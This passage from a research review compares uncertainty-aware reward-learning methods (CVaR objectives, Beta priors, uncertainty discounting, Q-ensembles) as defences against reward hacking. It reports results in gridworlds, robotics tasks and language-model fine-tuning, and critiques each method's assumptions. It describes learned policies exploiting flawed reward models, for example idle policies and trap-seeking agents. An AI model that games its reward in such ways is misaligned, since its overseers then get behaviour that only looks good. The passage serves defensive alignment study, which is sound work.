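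These gains are consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that the best policy for the posterior mean also has the highest expected true reward, because the theorem averages over every reward function in the posterior, and each of these tasks has a single true one. For TrashBot and Boxing, the researchers also reported the best of several values of $w$, which requires knowing the true performance. In another set of TrashBot results in the paper, the mixture collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps on grey, so its avoidance of the border is less certain than the table suggests.

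Sampling error may have contributed to the Reacher result. The comparisons contain no information about the unfamiliar region, so under a prior that treats positive and negative weights alike, the exact posterior mean of the region's weight would be zero. The sample mean was positive, and the arm trained on it often entered the region. Some samples were negative, which protected the cautious policy from this error.

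Javed and colleagues also varied the degree of caution. At tail fractions of 0.2 or more, policies behaved much like those that maximised the mean. Maximising CVaR alone ($w = 0$) made training unstable, and in a navigation task it produced a policy with both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one with $w = 0.2$. Entropic risk gave results similar to CVaR.

### Caution based on other kinds of uncertainty

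Several later methods apply caution without sampling from a posterior over reward functions. Their uncertainty estimates measure different things.

#### Trajectories with few comparisons

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) accounts for some trajectories appearing in far fewer comparisons than others. It fits a Beta distribution to the probability that a trajectory beats an average one, with parameters that behave like counts of wins and losses. Three wins and one loss give a standard deviation of 0.19, while 30 wins and 10 losses give 0.07. The method then uses this distribution as a prior when estimating each trajectory's reward. A second network learns a Gaussian reward for each step, and the policy maximises the CVaR of the total reward.

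The width of those Gaussians is poorly justified. The network draws a total reward, an update rule moves it towards the most probable value, and training minimises the squared difference between the drawn and updated values. If the updates run to convergence, the target is the same for every draw, and the loss is lowest when the Gaussians have no spread. The spread the policy uses may therefore depend on when training stops and on the network's dropout layers.

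The tests also involve a different risk, because the researchers added random noise to movements in marked regions. More feedback would not remove this noise. The synthetic labels also depended on time spent in these regions. The table shows the average reward over the worst tenth of episodes in three mazes.

| Maze | Ensemble of five, mean | Ensemble of five, CVaR | Beta prior, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
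| First | −60.0 | −60.0 | −16.6 |
| Second | 43.0 | 48.3 | 53.1 |
| Third | 41.8 | 19.2 | 48.9 |

The new method was best in all three mazes, although its results varied greatly between seeds in the first and third. Adding CVaR to the ensemble helped in one maze and hurt in another, but it reduced the time spent in risky regions in all three. On a task with a four-legged robot, the new method showed the usual trade-off between worst-tenth and average reward. Replacing CVaR with the mean lowered the worst-tenth reward from −2,215 to −2,635 and raised the average from −1,896 to −1,768.

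Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o judge their answers to 280 test prompts from 14 categories of harm. They report fewer harmful answers than with ordinary RLHF. They attribute this to harmful answers being rare in the data and therefore uncertain. If that is right, the method would not help with an exploit that looks like ordinary good answers.

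#### Disagreement about values and among annotators

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a factor that grows with uncertainty:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\,s_{\text{model}}+\beta\,s_{\text{human}})}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of five estimates of the action's total future reward, and $s_{\text{model}}$ is their standard deviation. The term $s_{\text{human}}$ is the standard deviation of the rewards that three synthetic annotators assign. The remaining symbols are adjustable weights.

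On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that offered a misleading reward, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard deep Q-network, from about 4,290 to 274. But one of the annotators gave the traps highly variable rewards by design, so the uncertainty signal partly marks where the traps are. In an ablation on a smaller grid, the agent made 16 trap visits per episode with no discount for disagreement, 9 with a discount for the annotators' disagreement alone, 4 with a discount for the value estimates' disagreement alone, and almost none with both. The agent on the larger grid earned an average reward of only 1.2, although reaching the goal was worth 10, so it probably missed the goal often.

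Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the formula's score only when $\mu$ is positive. An action with an estimated value of −10 and a denominator of 5 scores −2, which beats an action whose value is known to be −3. An arbitrary constant in the reward could therefore turn the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus.

#### Large ensembles of value networks

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions. The recorded rewards are known, but the values of actions missing from the recordings are uncertain, and ordinary training tends to overestimate them. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) introduced SAC-N, which trains $N$ value networks and updates them using the lowest of their estimates for the next state.

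Adding networks also makes the minimum more cautious, but the effect of each additional network shrinks rapidly. For independent Gaussian estimates, going from ten networks to a hundred lowers the average minimum by only about one standard deviation. According to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SAC-N often needs a large ensemble for stable performance. A variant of SAC-N adds a training term that makes the networks more diverse. Taking the minimum over the few members of a typical reward-model ensemble is much less cautious.

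### Why caution may work better here

The clearest successes came from problems with very few features. BROIL's grid had one feature for each colour, and the policy-gradient tasks had two or three hand-chosen features. In Reacher, the region missing from the demonstrations had a separate feature, so the posterior over that feature's weight stayed wide and optimizing CVaR could keep the arm away from the region. A language reward model has thousands of learned features, and an exploit may look like a good answer in all of them. Bayesian REX, with 64 pretrained features, is the closest of these methods to a language reward model, and its lower bound gave mixed results.

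Last-layer MCMC is feasible for language reward models too, so near-exact sampling is less of an obstacle. But the Seaquest result suggests that feature quality can matter more than accurate sampling of the weights.

Most language tasks also lack a true reward that a computer can easily check. Robotics researchers used such rewards to choose the weight on CVaR, to recognise the idle policies as exploits and to generate labels. Bayesian REX ranked its Atari demonstrations by game score, and Javed and colleagues ranked those for Reacher and Boxing by the true reward. Errors could still arise because episode length correlated with score, but the labels did not contain the consistent human biases, such as a preference for longer summaries, that caused errors across whole ensembles of language reward models.
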